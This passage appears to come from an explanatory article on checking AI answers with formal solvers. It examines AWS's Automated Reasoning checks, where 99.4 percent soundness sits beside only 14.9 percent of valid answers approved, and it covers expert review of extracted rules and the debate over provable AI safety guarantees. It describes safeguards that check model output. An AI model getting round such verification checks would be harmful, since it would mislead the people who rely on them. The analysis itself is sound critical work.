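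Xie and Du also tested the automatic process without manual corrections. It found 90 percent of the conflicts in a benchmark, while the language model GPT-5 found 19 percent without a solver. But the benchmark favored the system. Xie and Du had built it from the system's own output, which experts then corrected, so it was unlikely to include conflicts that the system had missed entirely. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may find more.

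### What Amazon's 99 percent measures

A solver can also test a language model's answers against the rules. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026) presents VerClin, which uses formalized guidelines to improve clinical answers. Amazon Web Services sells a general service of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks, and lists healthcare among its uses.

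According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a customer uploads a document, and the service extracts variables and logical rules from it. When a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into the same variables. A solver then checks the answer against the rules and the facts in the question. The result is "valid" if the answer follows from them, "invalid" if it contradicts them, and "satisfiable" if it does neither. The service reports the result but does not block the answer.

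A "valid" result covers only what the variables can express. In an example from AWS, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit homework late. The service might return "valid" if no variable records whether the note is fake.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". Readers may take this to mean that the service recognizes 99 of 100 correct answers. A paper by its developers, An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, reports a very different result. They tested the service on answers about 59 policy documents, without having experts revise the extracted rules. These were its 1,689 decisions:

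| | Approved as valid | Not approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer was valid | 169 | 962 |
| Answer was not valid | 10 | 548 |

The paper's main measure is soundness, the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals:

1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4 percent

The advertised figure probably refers to something similar. The service recognized only 169 of the 1,131 valid answers, or 14.9 percent. Its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4 percent. Of the 179 answers it approved, about one in 18 was wrong.

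A service that approved nothing would have 100 percent soundness. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstaining, and also report the other figures. They argue that in regulated industries a wrong approval does more harm than sending a correct answer back for revision or to a person. That is reasonable for a hospital too, but staff would have to deal with many correct answers that the service had not approved.

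The service is cautious partly because it translates each answer with three language models and approves the answer only if all three translations agree. With a single translation, it approved 317 valid answers instead of 169, but also 27 wrong ones instead of 10.

### What Amazon asks experts to review

AWS asks customers to review the extracted rules before using them. *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a report for experts who do not know formal logic. The report breaks the source document into numbered statements and shows which rules and variables are based on each one. It gives one score for how much of the document the rules cover and another for how faithfully they represent it. Customers also write test questions with expected answers and judge whether situations generated from the rules are realistic.

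An and colleagues spent several person-hours on such a review of an airline's refund policy. On 62 test items, the number of valid answers approved rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. Only about a third of the items were kept out of the revision, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions.

The solver also helped find a translation error. One extracted rule denied refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated. Another granted refunds to passengers the airline had not allowed to board. The document made the second case an exception to the first, but the translation omitted this, as in the rules about drug A. A test question about such a passenger exposed the contradiction.

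A faithful translation preserves any errors in the document. If a hospital uploaded the old Dutch diabetes guideline, the service could approve outdated advice because it matches the guideline.

### The dispute over provable guarantees

Researchers disagree about whether proofs can guarantee the safety of AI systems in general, partly because such proofs also depend on a formal description of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) argues that developers of sufficiently risky systems should have to provide strong evidence of safety, and that formal guarantees could plausibly supply it. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can describe the physical world accurately enough for the guarantees to carry over. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, one would have to simulate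 human bodies in far more detail than current science allows. One commenter replied that the proposals include narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Steve Omohundro, an advocate of provable safety, answered that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, and that physicists already know the basic laws behind everyday events. Other commenters doubted that anyone could get from those laws to reliable predictions about complex systems without experiments. A later talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes a similar point about biology, where the function of much human RNA is still unknown. ARIA (2025), the British research funding agency behind Dalrymple's program, announced that it would expand the program's mathematical tools instead of funding specialized AI systems to use them, because general AI systems had improved faster than expected.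 It later shifted the program's main applications from physical systems to cybersecurity (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). Software is easier to describe exactly than a patient's body, so success in cybersecurity would not answer Dickson's objection about biology.
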